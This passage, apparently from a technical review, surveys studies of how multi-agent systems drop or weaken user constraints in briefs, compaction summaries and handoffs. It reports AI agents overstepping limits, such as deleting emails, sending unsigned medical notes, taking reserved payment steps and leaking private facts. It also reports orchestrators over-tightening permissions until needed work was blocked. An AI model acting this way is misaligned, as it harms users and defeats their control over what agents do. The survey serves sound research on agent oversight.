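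The rate of hand-off losses depends on which builds are counted. Srivastava and colleagues found losses in 29 of the 292 builds they audited, or 10%. But four of the seven tasks involve no attachments, so their builds had no file_data field to lose. Among the 126 builds that needed the field, the rate is 23%. The contract-review task accounted for 24 of the 29 losses, across 42 builds. Two of the seven models, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, never lost the field, so the other five lost it in 24 of their 30 contract-review builds, or 80%.

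The concentration in one task probably arises because the contract-review specification has no section on the interface, so the orchestrator had the field name only from its general instructions. The customer-call specification repeats the name. An item's place in the context may therefore affect whether it reaches the brief, and a study could test this by putting the same item in different parts of the context.

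On contract review, builds with a missing field scored 0.18 on average and the rest scored 0.44. This gap overstates the effect of the missing field, because 12 of the 18 builds without a missing field came from Opus 5 and Kimi K3, which are also among the best builders in the benchmark. Those 12 were all six builds of the task from each model. A fair comparison would be between builds with and without the field from the same model.

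Srivastava and colleagues also ran three of the models in their makers' own coding tools, where the agent that reads the specification also writes the code. All of those builds read their attachments, whereas Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had each lost the field in 4 of 18 builds when briefing a subagent. The coding tools also supplied the specification as a file, so we can't credit the whole improvement to removing the brief. Srivastava and colleagues plan to give the subagent the same file, which might work just as well.

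Srivastava and colleagues call their rate a lower bound. If the orchestrator sent the field name only after the subagent had written the code, they recorded an implementation error, even though the original brief had lacked the name. They also looked for a cause only when the finished code failed, so the 29 don't include omissions where the subagent worked out the name by itself. Searching for the exact name can also overcount, because a reasonable paraphrase that the subagent then misread would count as a loss. Above all, a field name is only one thing an orchestrator can forget. They suspect that the briefs also dropped domain rules and answers from the user, which no text search can reliably find.

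### Planted facts at a bank

In *Governance at the Boundary*, Li and Wang (2026) present Fiducia-bench, a benchmark in which a model works as a bank analyst who checks customers for signs of money laundering. They put facts in each of its 100 task variants that, under the bank's written policy, either require or forbid the analyst to escalate the case. A small change can reverse the correct action, as when a holding company's stake falls from 26% to 24%.

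Li and Wang define constraint distance as the number of handoffs a fact must cross between the component that discovers it and the component that has to act on it. They compared three designs:

1. A single agent does everything, so the distance is always zero.
2. A fixed pipeline passes the case from intake to research to decision, and each stage sees only the previous stage's summary.
3. An orchestrator assigns work to subagents with limited tools and sees only their written reports.

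At distance two, Qwen2.5-32B, a fairly small open model, lost 9 of the 16 facts it had discovered in the pipeline and 22 of 26 in the orchestrator design. The stronger gpt-4.1-mini lost 1 of 30 in the pipeline and 1 of 18 in the orchestrator design. The single agent lost no facts with either model because it had no handoffs.

The 26 facts come from two opposite scenarios that Li and Wang designed. In one, a company has a hidden owner whom the analyst must identify, screen and report. The handoffs dropped 8 of the 10 discovered facts. When they dropped the owner, nobody screened that person and the bank escalated too little. In the other scenario, a customer shares a name with a politician but has a different birth date and nationality, which clears the customer. The handoffs dropped 14 of the 16 discovered facts, and the bank escalated an innocent customer. A list of relevant items should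 therefore include facts that permit an action as well as facts that forbid one, because a score that rewarded only warnings would favour an orchestrator that made its subagents too cautious.

The 22 of 26 figure combines omissions from briefs with omissions from subagents' reports. In the orchestrator design, a fact may pass from one subagent's report to the orchestrator, then into another subagent's brief. Li and Wang count it as carried only if it appears in every handoff along the way. If reports and briefs omitted facts at the same rate, that rate would have to be about 61% to produce the combined loss of 85%. But the reports could also account for the whole loss, with the briefs repeating everything the orchestrator received. Li and Wang could calculate separate rates for reports and briefs from their logs, but they don't give them.

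The test for whether a fact survived may also be too strict. It looks for fixed strings, which in the politician scenario are "dob_mismatch" and "nationality_mismatch". A report that explained both discrepancies in ordinary English might fail, while one that copied the labels from the model's tools would pass. Part of the difference between the two models could therefore come from how they word their reports.

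Only 8 of the 596 runs in the main comparison ended with the task done, no critical violation and the right decision on escalation. In most runs the agents never discovered the relevant fact, and the loss rates apply only to the runs in which they did. Both models are old by the standards of 2026, so we can infer little from their rates about how current orchestrators brief. The paired scenarios and the idea of constraint distance should stay useful for longer.

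### How little eighteen builds can show

The usual 95% interval for a proportion p measured on n cases is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Opus 5 lost the field in none of 18 builds, so its interval has zero width, which wrongly implies certainty that the model never loses the field. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show with simulated data that such intervals are too narrow for small samples, and recommend Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one instead. When a model has no losses, Wilson's upper limit is 3.84 ÷ (n + 3.84), where 3.84 is 1.96 squared. For 18 builds the limit is 18%, so Opus 5 could lose the field in roughly one build in six and, with some luck, still have no losses in 18.

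| Study | Model | Lost | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Opus 5 | 0/18 | 0–18% |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Kimi K3 | 0/18 | 0–18% |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Opus 4.8 | 4/18 | 9–45% |
| Srivastava and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 4/18 | 9–45% |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Sonnet 4.6 | 6/18 | 16–56% |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Haiku 4.5 | 7/18 | 20–61% |
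| Srivastava and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B | 8/18 | 25–66% |
| Li and Wang, orchestrator design | Qwen2.5-32B | 22/26 | 66–94% |
| Li and Wang, orchestrator design | gpt-4.1-mini | 1/18 | 1–26% |

The intervals for Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 overlap, and Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.10 for the difference, so the audit doesn't establish that the newer model briefs better. The difference between Opus 5 and GPT-OSS-120B is much clearer (p ≈ 0.003).

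Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat every case as independent. Each model's 18 builds cover only three tasks, each run three times under each of two settings. Nearly all the losses fell on contract review, where Opus 5 had no losses in six builds, a result compatible with a loss rate of up to 39%. Li and Wang's 26 facts come from variants of only two scenarios. Items within one brief aren't independent either, since a hastily written brief is likely to omit several at once. Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard correction for such clusters also fails in small samples, and they prefer a Bayesian model that lets tasks differ in difficulty. More tasks would help most. A study would need about 73 independent builds to bring the upper limit for a model with no losses down to 5%.

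### Constraints lost in compaction

Far more data exists on compaction summaries, a related kind of message. When an agent's context is nearly full, the harness has a model summarise it, discards the original and lets the agent continue from the summary.

Wang and colleagues began with an agent that suggested emails to delete and had been told "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, it never deleted anything before compaction. Afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction. When the user's next message restated the rule, the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions fell to 13. The omission rate doesn't measure these remaining failures, because an agent can disregard a constraint it receives in full.

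Wang and colleagues then added 15 hand-written constraints, one at a time, to long conversations and agent logs. The summaries kept 17% of them on average. Retention depended heavily on length. On one set of agent logs, it was around 90% when the context held 10,000 tokens and declined as the context grew to 100,000. Constraints near the end were usually kept more often than those at the start, and calling a constraint important helped somewhat. They checked their judge against a human annotator on 50 summaries, and the two agreed on all of them.

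Newer models do better, but unevenly. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents three rules against cheating and checked whether each summary kept them. Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 of the three rules and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73, although both were explicitly prompted to include constraints. In 44 real coding sessions, the summaries lost 19% of the users' constraints overall, but the rate was 6% for constraints describing features to build, 36% for instructions about how to work and 37% for those about what to leave alone. If briefs follow the same pattern, the invoice brief is typical in keeping the five-minute target but omitting the test database. An overall omission rate would hide this pattern because features were the largest group.

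Retention was 17% in one study and 81% in the other, which shows how much depends on the choice of items. Wang and colleagues inserted constraints that were not part of the original conversation, while Salle and colleagues collected ones that users had written for the work at hand. The studies also used different models. Neither figure is a good estimate for briefs, because a brief should leave out most of the context and an orchestrator can write one long before its context is full.

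Losses also compound when each summary builds on the last. In Salle and colleagues' runs, the average number of missing rules rose from 0.92 of three after the first compaction to 1.93 by the tenth. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) attributes most of the loss in its chains of notes to agents writing each note from the previous one, and points out that the same problem applies to a subagent briefed from an earlier brief. In Claude Code, a user's rule may have to pass through three briefs. If each brief had a 10% chance of dropping the rule, the overall chance of losing it would be about 27%.

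### Forgetting, choosing and not knowing

Suppose an orchestrator leaves the test-database rule out of 20 briefs in 100. It may have lost track of the rule, judged it unnecessary (perhaps correctly, because the project's settings already point to the test database), or remembered it without seeing that it applied to the subtask. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* gives this last explanation for the gaps in its notes, saying that the writers left out observations because they didn't know the observations mattered. The omission rate is 20% in every case, but the remedies differ, and none is needed if the orchestrator was right to leave the rule out.

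Some evidence suggests that models become less reliable at following prohibitions in particular. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) tracked two formatting rules as conversations grew longer. Three of four models increasingly broke a ban on bullet points, while all four kept starting their answers with a required status line. The paper tested whether models follow rules, not whether they include them in briefs, but an orchestrator that has stopped following a prohibition seems unlikely to pass it on.

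To investigate a particular omission, one can ask the orchestrator what it knows. After it has written the brief, the harness copies its context and asks the copy to list every condition that applies to the subtask. Using a copy keeps the question from influencing the rest of the run. The list and the brief can then agree or differ:

| | In the brief | Not in the brief |
|---|---|---|
| On the list | The orchestrator passed the item on | It could recall the item, but chose to omit it or overlooked it while writing |
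| Not on the list | It passed the item on, and the list is incomplete | It had forgotten the item or didn't see that it applied |

A direct question can help explain why an item is missing from both. If the copy correctly answers "Which database may this job use?", the orchestrator still had the rule but didn't connect it to the subtask. However, the question also serves as a reminder, so a correct answer shows only that the model could retrieve the rule, not that it considered the rule when writing the brief.

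Asking for a list seems to bring out constraints that a summary drops. Wang and colleagues had a separate model with 9 billion parameters read each user message and list any constraints, and it captured 90% to 95% of them. Telling the summarising model to preserve every constraint helped much less, with retention still below 40% on long chats. An orchestrator that lists constraints by looking back over a full context may therefore miss some too. Its list is acceptable for testing what it has retained, but the list used to calculate the omission rate should come from a person or a separate reading of the messages.

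An experiment would be more convincing evidence of why the orchestrator left a listed item out of the brief than its own explanation, which may be invented. In half the runs, the harness loads a file containing the test-database rule into the subagent's context, and in every run the orchestrator is told whether the file is loaded. An orchestrator that omits the rule by choice should include it when the subagent has no other source. If it omits the rule equally often with and without the file, the omissions probably don't depend on what the subagent needs.

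## Constraints that are passed on in weakened form

"Rounding may need a look" is the invoice brief's version of "Any change to rounding needs the accountant's approval". The topic is still there, so a program that searches the brief for "rounding" will report that the orchestrator passed item 5 on. Adding more search words doesn't help much, because a sentence can contain all of them and still leave the subagent free to do as it likes:

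| Sentence in the brief | Mentions rounding, accountant and approval | Still blocks an unapproved change |
|---|---|---|
| Don't change the rounding without the accountant's approval. | Yes | Yes |
| The accountant's approval for rounding changes is a formality. | Yes | Hardly |
| Run rounding changes past the accountant if there's time. | Two of three | Only if there's time |
| Leave the rounding exactly as it is. | One of three | Yes |

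The last sentence scores poorly in the search even though it is stricter than the user's rule. The search therefore errs in both directions, so a grader has to work out what the subagent may do under the brief.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, call this kind of loss constraint drift, in which a rule loses its operational force even though a prompt or summary may still mention it. In one of their examples, "do not delete outside auth" (a folder) becomes "clean up irrelevant files". They hold that a rule has force only if, among other things, the agent has the rule when it acts and someone can check the action against it. A rule that includes "if there's time" fails the second condition because nobody could tell afterwards whether the subagent had broken it.

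### The parts of a blocking condition

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, by Yiheng Sun and colleagues, divides a condition that blocks an action into four fields:

1. Stop status: the agent may not take the action yet.
2. Prerequisite: what has to happen first.
3. Owner: who can settle the matter.
4. Fallback: what the agent may do in the meantime.

Item 5 supplies the first three. The user gave no fallback, so the orchestrator would have to add one, such as keeping the current rounding and describing the proposed change in the report. The sentence in the invoice brief contains none of the four.

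The experiment uses invented office tasks, such as sending a vendor summary that still lacks a security review. A reviewer model with the full policy identifies the missing approval. A separate call then writes a handoff, and an executor model, which can't see the policy, picks an action from a list. The handoffs are summaries, plans and notes passed along a workflow, but the executor depends on them much as a subagent depends on a brief. In all 1,296 episodes of the main experiment, the reviewer identified the condition correctly, so any loss came later. Sun and colleagues scored the message and the action separately.

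| How the experimenters had the handoff written | Condition weakened or lost | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Full condition passed on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Approval left for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeated assurances that the risk is low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Several rounds of compression | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Condition folded into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Earlier case cited as a precedent | 38.3% | 24.2% |
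| Compression that keeps the message's structure | 27.8% | 0% |

Repeated compression damaged the most messages (97.2%) but led to about half as many forbidden actions as deferring the approval. Perhaps the executor assumes a deferred approval will be resolved without its help, while a compressed message just gives it less information, but the experiment didn't test this. The 97.2% also includes messages that left the condition out, because the score doesn't distinguish a weakened condition from a deleted one. Compressed handoffs lost the stop status in 86% of cases and the prerequisite in 74%.

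The rates of forbidden action also depend on the executor's instructions. Sun and colleagues told the executor to treat the handoff as authoritative and caveats as non-blocking, so an executor that read "approval is a formality" and went ahead was following its instructions. A subagent without those instructions might hold back more often.

The experimenters induced these distortions, so 76.7% isn't the share of approvals that orchestrators weaken without such inducement. Models also differed greatly under similar pressure. Across all conditions, including the undamaged controls, DeepSeek V4 Pro without extended reasoning weakened or lost the condition in 70.4% of 216 episodes. In a smaller validation set, GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning did so in 2.9% of 68 episodes.

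### A safe outcome from a damaged message

Sun and colleagues next took 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, and ran each through two executor set-ups. The executors chose a forbidden action 85.2% of the time. Inserting all four fields into the handoffs reduced this to zero, and the executors recognised the block in 99.2% of runs, up from 6.2%.

They then left the handoff messages unchanged and prompted the executor to check for visible authorization before acting. Forbidden actions fell to 1.6%, although 95.3% of the messages were still damaged. Anyone scoring only outcomes would have rated these messages almost as highly as the repaired ones. In the invoice case, a subagent that always asks before altering a calculation would make "Rounding may need a look" seem harmless. The fault would show up only if a less careful subagent read the same sentence, or if the first subagent copied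 it into a brief of its own.

Another comparison, with newly written handoffs, suggests that the stop status matters most. Adding only that field cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the prerequisite left them at 73.4%. So "the accountant hasn't approved any rounding changes" may prevent far fewer forbidden actions than "don't change the rounding", even though a careful reader could infer the second from the first. The repairs also updated status flags attached to the message, so the added text may not explain the whole effect.

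Some of these fields are harder to score than others. Five model judges assessed 240 handoffs without being told how each had been produced or what the executor did. Their majority verdict on whether the condition still blocked the action matched the study's automated checker 93% of the time. Agreement was only 65% on whether the message named an owner, so a score for the whole condition is more dependable than one for that field.

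### Facts that outlast the limits on their use

*Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) studies constraints that models themselves weaken when they pass on information. In each of its 36 scenarios, one agent summarises a conversation for another agent that can't see it. The conversation mixes facts the second agent needs with private details and limits on their use. For example, someone has an appointment with an immigration lawyer, but the coordinator should learn only that the person is unavailable. These messages are summaries rather than briefs, since the first agent condenses a conversation and doesn't divide a task.

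An LLM judge gives each constraint 1 if the summary preserves it, 0.75 if it is paraphrased, 0.35 if it is weakened and 0 if it is omitted. The survival score is the average of these values. On 100 items labelled by two of the researchers, the judge's agreement with them was κ = 0.74, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The three constraints in the invoice brief average 0.45 if the rounding sentence counts as weakening the user's rule, and 0.33 if it counts as contradicting it, because the rubric scores a contradiction as an omission.

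Limits on use survived at about 0.80 in summaries with no length limit and 0.57 under a 25-word cap, while the needed facts stayed near the maximum. Of the three main models, only DeepSeek-R1-32B fits these headline figures, falling from 0.78 to 0.58. GPT-5-mini fell from 0.98 to 0.69 and Qwen3-32B from 0.94 to 0.56. All three scored at least 0.97 on facts under the cap. However, the conversations average only 29 words, so an orchestrator working from a real session has far more to leave out. GPT-5-mini's uncapped summaries were about three times as long as the text they summarised.

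Under the cap, the models deleted between 25% and 39% of the limits outright and weakened only 1% to 7%, so the average of 0.57 does not mean that they softened nearly every limit. In free summaries, DeepSeek weakened 10% and deleted 11%. When told to preserve the limits, all three models stopped deleting them outright, but each still weakened about 4%, or three limits in 72. These numbers are small, but they suggest that an instruction that stops omission may still leave some weakening, which can't be detected from the omission rate alone.

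### How plainly a limit has to be worded

Wang, Goyal and colleagues tested how much weakening matters by keeping the private fact in the handoff and changing only the sentence restricting it. The table shows how many of 48 outputs disclosed the fact. The first number counts matches to forbidden phrases and their listed variants. The number in brackets is a model judge's count, which also includes paraphrases and hints at the kind of secret involved.

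| Limit in the handoff | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 (48) | 38 (47) | 35 (48) |
| "Use discretion" | 35 (44) | 24 (36) | 18 (31) |
| A request to consider not disclosing it | 6 (10) | 5 (6) | 2 (1) |
| A statement that it is confidential | 2 (8) | 2 (3) | 3 (4) |
| An order not to disclose it | 2 (2) | 2 (1) | 1 (2) |

By the first count, information leaked in 73%, 50% and 38% of cases with the vague wording, and in no more than 6% with the two most explicit wordings. Politeness made surprisingly little difference. A request to consider not disclosing something leaves the choice to the reader, as "use discretion" does, but it specifies what to withhold. If the same holds for other constraints, "please consider asking the accountant before changing the rounding" would be much safer than "be careful with the rounding", and graders would be wrong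 to mark down every "please".

These results suggest that the credit of 0.35 for a weakened limit is generous for two of the three models. By the judge's count, "use discretion" prevented 4 leaks with GPT-5-mini while an outright order prevented 46, so the vague wording had 9% of the order's effect. The same calculation gives 24% for DeepSeek and 37% for Qwen.

Blaming every leak on the handoff would exaggerate the harm handoffs cause, because leaks also occurred in a control without one. There, a single agent read the whole conversation, including the explicit limits, and still disclosed the private fact in 20 of 48 cases with GPT-5-mini and 11 of 48 with DeepSeek. When an agent instead received a handoff that stated the limit explicitly, it disclosed the fact in 2 cases with GPT-5-mini and 1 with DeepSeek. A clear restatement can evidently protect a fact better than the original conversation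 does.

### Weakened briefs without induced distortions

In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied briefs that orchestrators wrote without being asked to distort them. In each of the 600 office tasks, the user wants some preparation done but reserves the final step. For instance, an agent might have to validate vendor payments and draft a batch, but not pay anyone before the user approves. The agents have tools for both the preparation and the final step. In the hierarchical set-ups, an orchestrator briefs subagents, which may brief others, through up to three levels. The orchestrators had to write each brief under fixed headings, including one for the limits of the user's authorization.

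The heading didn't prevent the loss. With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model in mid-2026, an LLM judge found that the constraint was weakened or absent for an acting agent in 35% to 63.5% of runs, depending on the hierarchy. The average was 44.7% when networks of equal peers were included. The agents took a reserved action in only 0.6% of those runs, because Sol seldom took one even when its instructions didn't forbid it.

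Xu and colleagues then kept Sol as the top orchestrator and replaced the agents below it with the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano. In the hierarchies, the share of runs with a reserved action rose from 1.0% to 24.9%, though the constraint went missing about as often as before. The earlier agents had mostly avoided reserved actions even when the constraint was missing, which hid the bad briefs. Nous Research recommends pairing a strong orchestrator with cheaper subagents in this way to save money.

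One run closely resembles the rounding case. A user wanted a cardiology note drafted "for my signature before it goes back to the referrer". Sol's roughly 1,700-character brief to one half of the hierarchy asked for the note to be clearly marked for signature but didn't say not to send it. Its brief to the other half did include that condition. Three Nano subagents, one in the first half and two in the second, each sent the note to the referrer, released it to the patient and filed it in an outside record system. We can't blame the wording of the first brief alone, because the subagent in that half never saw it. An intermediate orchestrator had forwarded a blank message, and another blank message kept the condition from the other two subagents. The harness passes on whatever an agent wrote just before calling the transfer tool, which may be nothing. Since the study combines weakened and absent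 constraints in one rate, we don't know how many losses were blank messages.

Most losses occurred at the first handoff, even in three-level hierarchies, where it accounted for 72% of them. If each of the three briefs had the same 10% chance of losing a constraint, the first would account for only 37%. The first brief, written from the user's own words, is therefore the most useful one to score when there isn't time to score them all.

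The loss rates need some caution. Sol's rate was 44.7%, compared with 1.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1.2% for GPT-5.4 Nano, but Xu and colleagues ran Sol with its reasoning switched off. The results for Qwen3.7 Plus are inconsistent. Its stated rate is 1.1%, but a separate count lists 733 losses, which would be 15% of its 4,800 runs.

In three-level hierarchies, Gemini's agents took reserved actions in 23% of runs, but the judge found a weakened or missing constraint in only 1%. Either the agents ignored constraints they had received, or the judge missed many cases where a constraint was weakened or dropped. The judge caught 83% of the cases that people had marked in a test sample, so agents ignoring constraints probably explains more of the gap.

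### Keeping a constraint's force

The simplest remedy is to keep the user's rules out of the text that a model rewrites. In the compaction study, Wang and colleagues attached a separately extracted list of constraints to each summary. On multiple-choice questions about what to do next, the share of answers that respected the constraint rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. A harness could attach a similar list to briefs, but it would have to select the rules relevant to each subtask, which the study didn't test. Copying rules word for word would prevent them from being weakened as they are passed on, but only if they had been extracted correctly. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces the remaining errors to extraction.

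Typed fields, which give each kind of information a fixed slot, have a mixed record. When Wang, Goyal and colleagues attached a list of permitted audiences to every fact, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek leaked in none of 48 cases each, and Qwen leaked in 4. But the researchers had filled in those lists from their own answer key. When they reversed the permissions, leaks rose to 44, 38 and 35, about as many as with no limit.

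Overall, limits survived no better when models filled in structured fields themselves than when they wrote free text. Survival was slightly lower with structured fields for GPT-5-mini (0.94 against 0.98 in free text) and Qwen (0.85 against 0.94), and slightly higher for DeepSeek (0.83 against 0.78). Structure helped more on 493 agent traces from PrivacyLens, a privacy dataset by other researchers, where survival was 0.47 in free text, 0.73 with typed fields and 0.79 with a template that separated the facts from their context.

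Xu and colleagues tested setting tool permissions from the user's original request. A separate model reads the request and decides whether the agents may use each tool immediately, only after approval, or never. In one version, the harness checks every tool call against these rules, regardless of what is in the briefs. In the other, each orchestrator passes the rules down with its briefs and may tighten them but not loosen them.

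With Sol directing Nano agents, the first version cut the share of runs with reserved actions from 12.5% to 2.0% and lowered task completion by 4.5 percentage points. The second eliminated reserved actions but lowered completion by 36.3 points, because the orchestrators kept tightening the rules until they blocked half of the tool calls that the tasks required. A brief can also be too strict. "Don't touch anything that affects rounding" might stop the invoice subagent from rewriting the query at all, yet that sentence would lose no points on a score based only on weakened constraints.

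Checking tool calls works best when the forbidden step has its own tool, such as one that issues payments. The invoice subagent would change the rounding with the same editing tool it uses to rewrite the query, so the check would have to detect that change within an otherwise permitted edit.

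## Rerunning a subagent with more or less context

Comparing a brief with the conversation behind it reveals which facts are missing, but not how much their absence changes the subagent's work. To find that out, we can run the same subagent on the same task several times, change only what it reads at the start, and compare the results. The studies below all do this with a known right outcome. (Comparing reruns without one is a separate problem.)

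For the invoice export, the harness would save the project files and databases as they were when the orchestrator delegated the job, and start every rerun from that copy. The subagent's model, tools and standing instructions would stay the same. A program would then check whether the export finishes in under five minutes, keeps the column order and rounds amounts as before, and whether the subagent avoided a decoy of the live database. Each check needs its own score, because a subagent that wasn't told about the test database may still write an excellent query.

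| What the subagent reads | What a comparison with the brief alone shows |
|---|---|
| The brief plus the user's original request | Whether the brief lost something from the user's first message |
| The brief plus the orchestrator's full context | Whether anything the orchestrator knew would have helped, less any harm from the extra reading |
| The brief with one missing item restored | Whether that omission mattered |
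| The brief with one item removed | Whether the subagent needed that item |
| A brief written from the answer key | How well this subagent can do with a good brief |

The user's original request only complained that the export was slow, so adding it probably wouldn't keep the subagent off the live database. If adding the full context keeps it off, the orchestrator left out something from later in the conversation. Restoring only the test-database rule would show whether that omission was the cause. The experiment that put missing approval fields back into 64 handoffs used the same method.

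One run per version of the brief isn't enough, because a subagent can succeed on one run and fail on the next with the same brief. If it succeeds 60% of the time, two runs with the same brief will disagree 48% of the time, and half of those disagreements will look like an improvement. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a drop in success from 80% to 70%, each version needs about 290 independent runs. Using the same tasks for both versions usually reduces that number.

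### The information a message loses

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, work out what a message costs a reader who makes the best possible use of it. Call the writer's context H, the message M and the outcome the reader has to predict Y. Log loss charges the reader −log p, where p is the probability it gave to what turned out to be true. Being certain of the truth costs nothing, and confident errors cost a lot. According to the account of their theorem by Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, replacing H with M raises the average loss by

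I(Y; H | M)

This is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much more someone who has read the message could learn about the outcome Y from the context. A short message can have zero loss if it keeps everything relevant to Y.

Suppose users restrict half of all export jobs to the test database and allow the live one in the other half, and the full conversation always makes the user's choice, Y, clear. If the brief doesn't mention databases, the reader can only give each option a 50% chance, so the average loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). With the full conversation, the loss would be zero, so the brief is missing 0.69 nats of information about Y.

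Suppose the orchestrator writes "Be careful with the data" in 80% of the restricted jobs and 20% of the others. A reader who knows these rates puts the chance of a restriction at 80% when the sentence is there and 20% when it isn't. The average loss is −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.50 nats. The vague sentence therefore recovers 0.19 nats, a little over a quarter of what the plain rule would recover.

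The answer depends on what we choose as Y and on what else the subagent can read. If Y is whether the export meets the five-minute target, leaving out the rule may make no difference. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) measures a message's gain relative to what its receiver already has, so repeating a rule that the subagent has loaded from a project file gains nothing. That gain equals a conditional mutual information only under an idealised assumption the paper calls "zero slack", but real subagents can overlook a sentence that an ideal reader would use.

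A message can also be accurate but omit the information its recipient needs. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) describes a case in which agents report their own probabilities perfectly and the final decision-maker still loses log 2, or 0.69 nats. This can happen when the answer depends on how two observations combine. For example, if a job is safe only when two settings match, and each agent sees one setting, each can only report a 50% chance that the job is safe. The messages in this case are reports from agents, but an orchestrator can cause the same loss in a brief by passing on its verdicts without the observations behind them.

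The formula is an average over many jobs, so it describes an orchestrator's habits better than it describes any single brief. It also leaves out the work needed to fill a gap in a brief. Ao and colleagues recommend judging communication by the complete decisions it supports and the work needed to finish the cases it leaves unresolved. A missing file name that takes the subagent a minute to find would then count as a minute of work.

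### Why the full context can do worse

An orchestrator writes its brief from its context, so the brief can't contain more information about the right outcome than the context does:

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; H)

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) uses the data processing inequality to argue that a single agent uses information more efficiently than several agents with the same budget of reasoning tokens. In the paper's experiments, single agents matched or beat multi-agent systems on questions that require chaining several facts together.

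The argument assumes what Tran and Kiela call "perfect context utilization", meaning that the single agent uses everything in its context. They predict that multi-agent systems will become competitive when this assumption fails. When they masked and replaced text in the context, the multi-agent systems overtook the single agents once the damage was heavy.

Length alone can have a similar effect. Anchan and Sen gave gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, the same 100 arithmetic problems with increasing amounts of unrelated text in front of them. An instruction at the very top asked for the answer on a line in a set format. As the context grew from about 100 tokens to 63,000, the share of wrong numbers barely changed, from 5.5% to 6.0%, but the share of responses without that line rose from 0% to 25.5%. Of the 51 responses without the line, 47 still had the right number. The instruction was always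 in the model's context, so there is no loss under the inequality.

The test-database rule can get lost in a copied conversation in the same way. A brief that repeats the rule just before the work begins may protect it better, as explicit handoffs did for private facts in experiments by Wang, Goyal and colleagues.

Anchan and Sen therefore correct for length when they measure what a message loses. They run the same stretch of work from the full history and from a note, and express each result as a log loss G, the negative logarithm of the probability of success. Their handoff tax is

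h = G(note) − G(full history) + the extra loss expected from the longer history

They estimate the last term separately, from how often a single agent fails as its context grows. If h is positive, the subagent did worse with the note than expected given the note's shorter length, presumably because the note left something out.

They measured the tax with gpt-oss-20b on ledgers of transactions such as deposits, withdrawals and fees. Some transactions refer to an earlier one only by its identifier, so the agent has to find the amount in the history or the note. On each of 100 ledgers, the model processed twelve transactions, then processed the next five twice, once with the history and once with the note. The note is for a successor agent that continues the same ledger.

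| Tokens allowed per note | Tokens written | Steps failed | Handoff tax (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 137 | 3.2% | 0.077 |
| 300 | 183 | 2.0% | 0.036 |
| 900 | 255 | 1.8% | 0.015 |

The model failed 5.2% of the steps with the full history, which was worse than with even the shortest notes. Anyone who treated the full-history result as the best possible would have concluded that the notes lost nothing.

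For the middle notes, the log loss over the five transactions was about 0.146 nats lower than with the history. Given the difference in length, it should have been 0.172 lower, which leaves a shortfall of 0.026. One note in 100 also failed to carry the balance forward, adding 0.010 for a total of 0.036. (The figures exclude percentage fees, because one wrong balance makes every later fee wrong too.)

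The 95% interval for that total runs from −0.10 to 0.18, so the experiment doesn't establish that these notes lost any information. The correction also treats length as the only cause of errors from a long history. Such a history contains the agent's earlier mistakes too, and these can cause new ones that a clean note would prevent.

The estimates suggest that the longer notes were worth their length. Between the shortest notes and the middle ones, each extra token reduced the tax by about 0.0009 nats, while reading an extra token added only about 0.00004 nats over the next five transactions. Even with a large margin of error, omitting an amount the successor needs looks much more harmful than adding a sentence it doesn't need.

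Anchan and Sen then used the measured tax and the effect of length to predict results on whole ledgers. They compared a single agent with a chain of agents, each of which handled five transactions and then wrote the next agent a note of up to 300 tokens, the middle allowance. The table shows the share of ledgers the single agent and the chain each got right, again leaving out the fees.

| Transactions | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Chain, predicted | Chain, observed |
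|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The chain won at every ledger length tested, as predicted, and every prediction was within 9 percentage points of the result. But Anchan and Sen settled the details of the analysis only after all the runs were complete, which makes the close fit less impressive. They also predicted that a single agent would win on ledgers of fewer than ten transactions, but they tested no ledgers with fewer than 20.

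### Looking for a better ceiling

If reading the full context can hold a subagent back, a brief that does as well as the full context may still have gaps. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a condition that shows how large the remaining gap can be. The messages are again for a successor, a model that takes over another agent's unfinished work and has to respect earlier decisions, use updated facts and avoid repeating completed steps. GPT-4.1 wrote all the summaries and structured records, so differences between the receiving models don't come from different writers. The table shows how GPT-5.4 did on 739 invented tasks.

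| What GPT-5.4 received | Tasks with every requirement met |
|---|---|
| A prose summary | 42.8% |
| The latest part of the transcript | 44.7% |
| A structured record of facts, decisions and remaining work | 52.1% |
| The full history | 57.9% |
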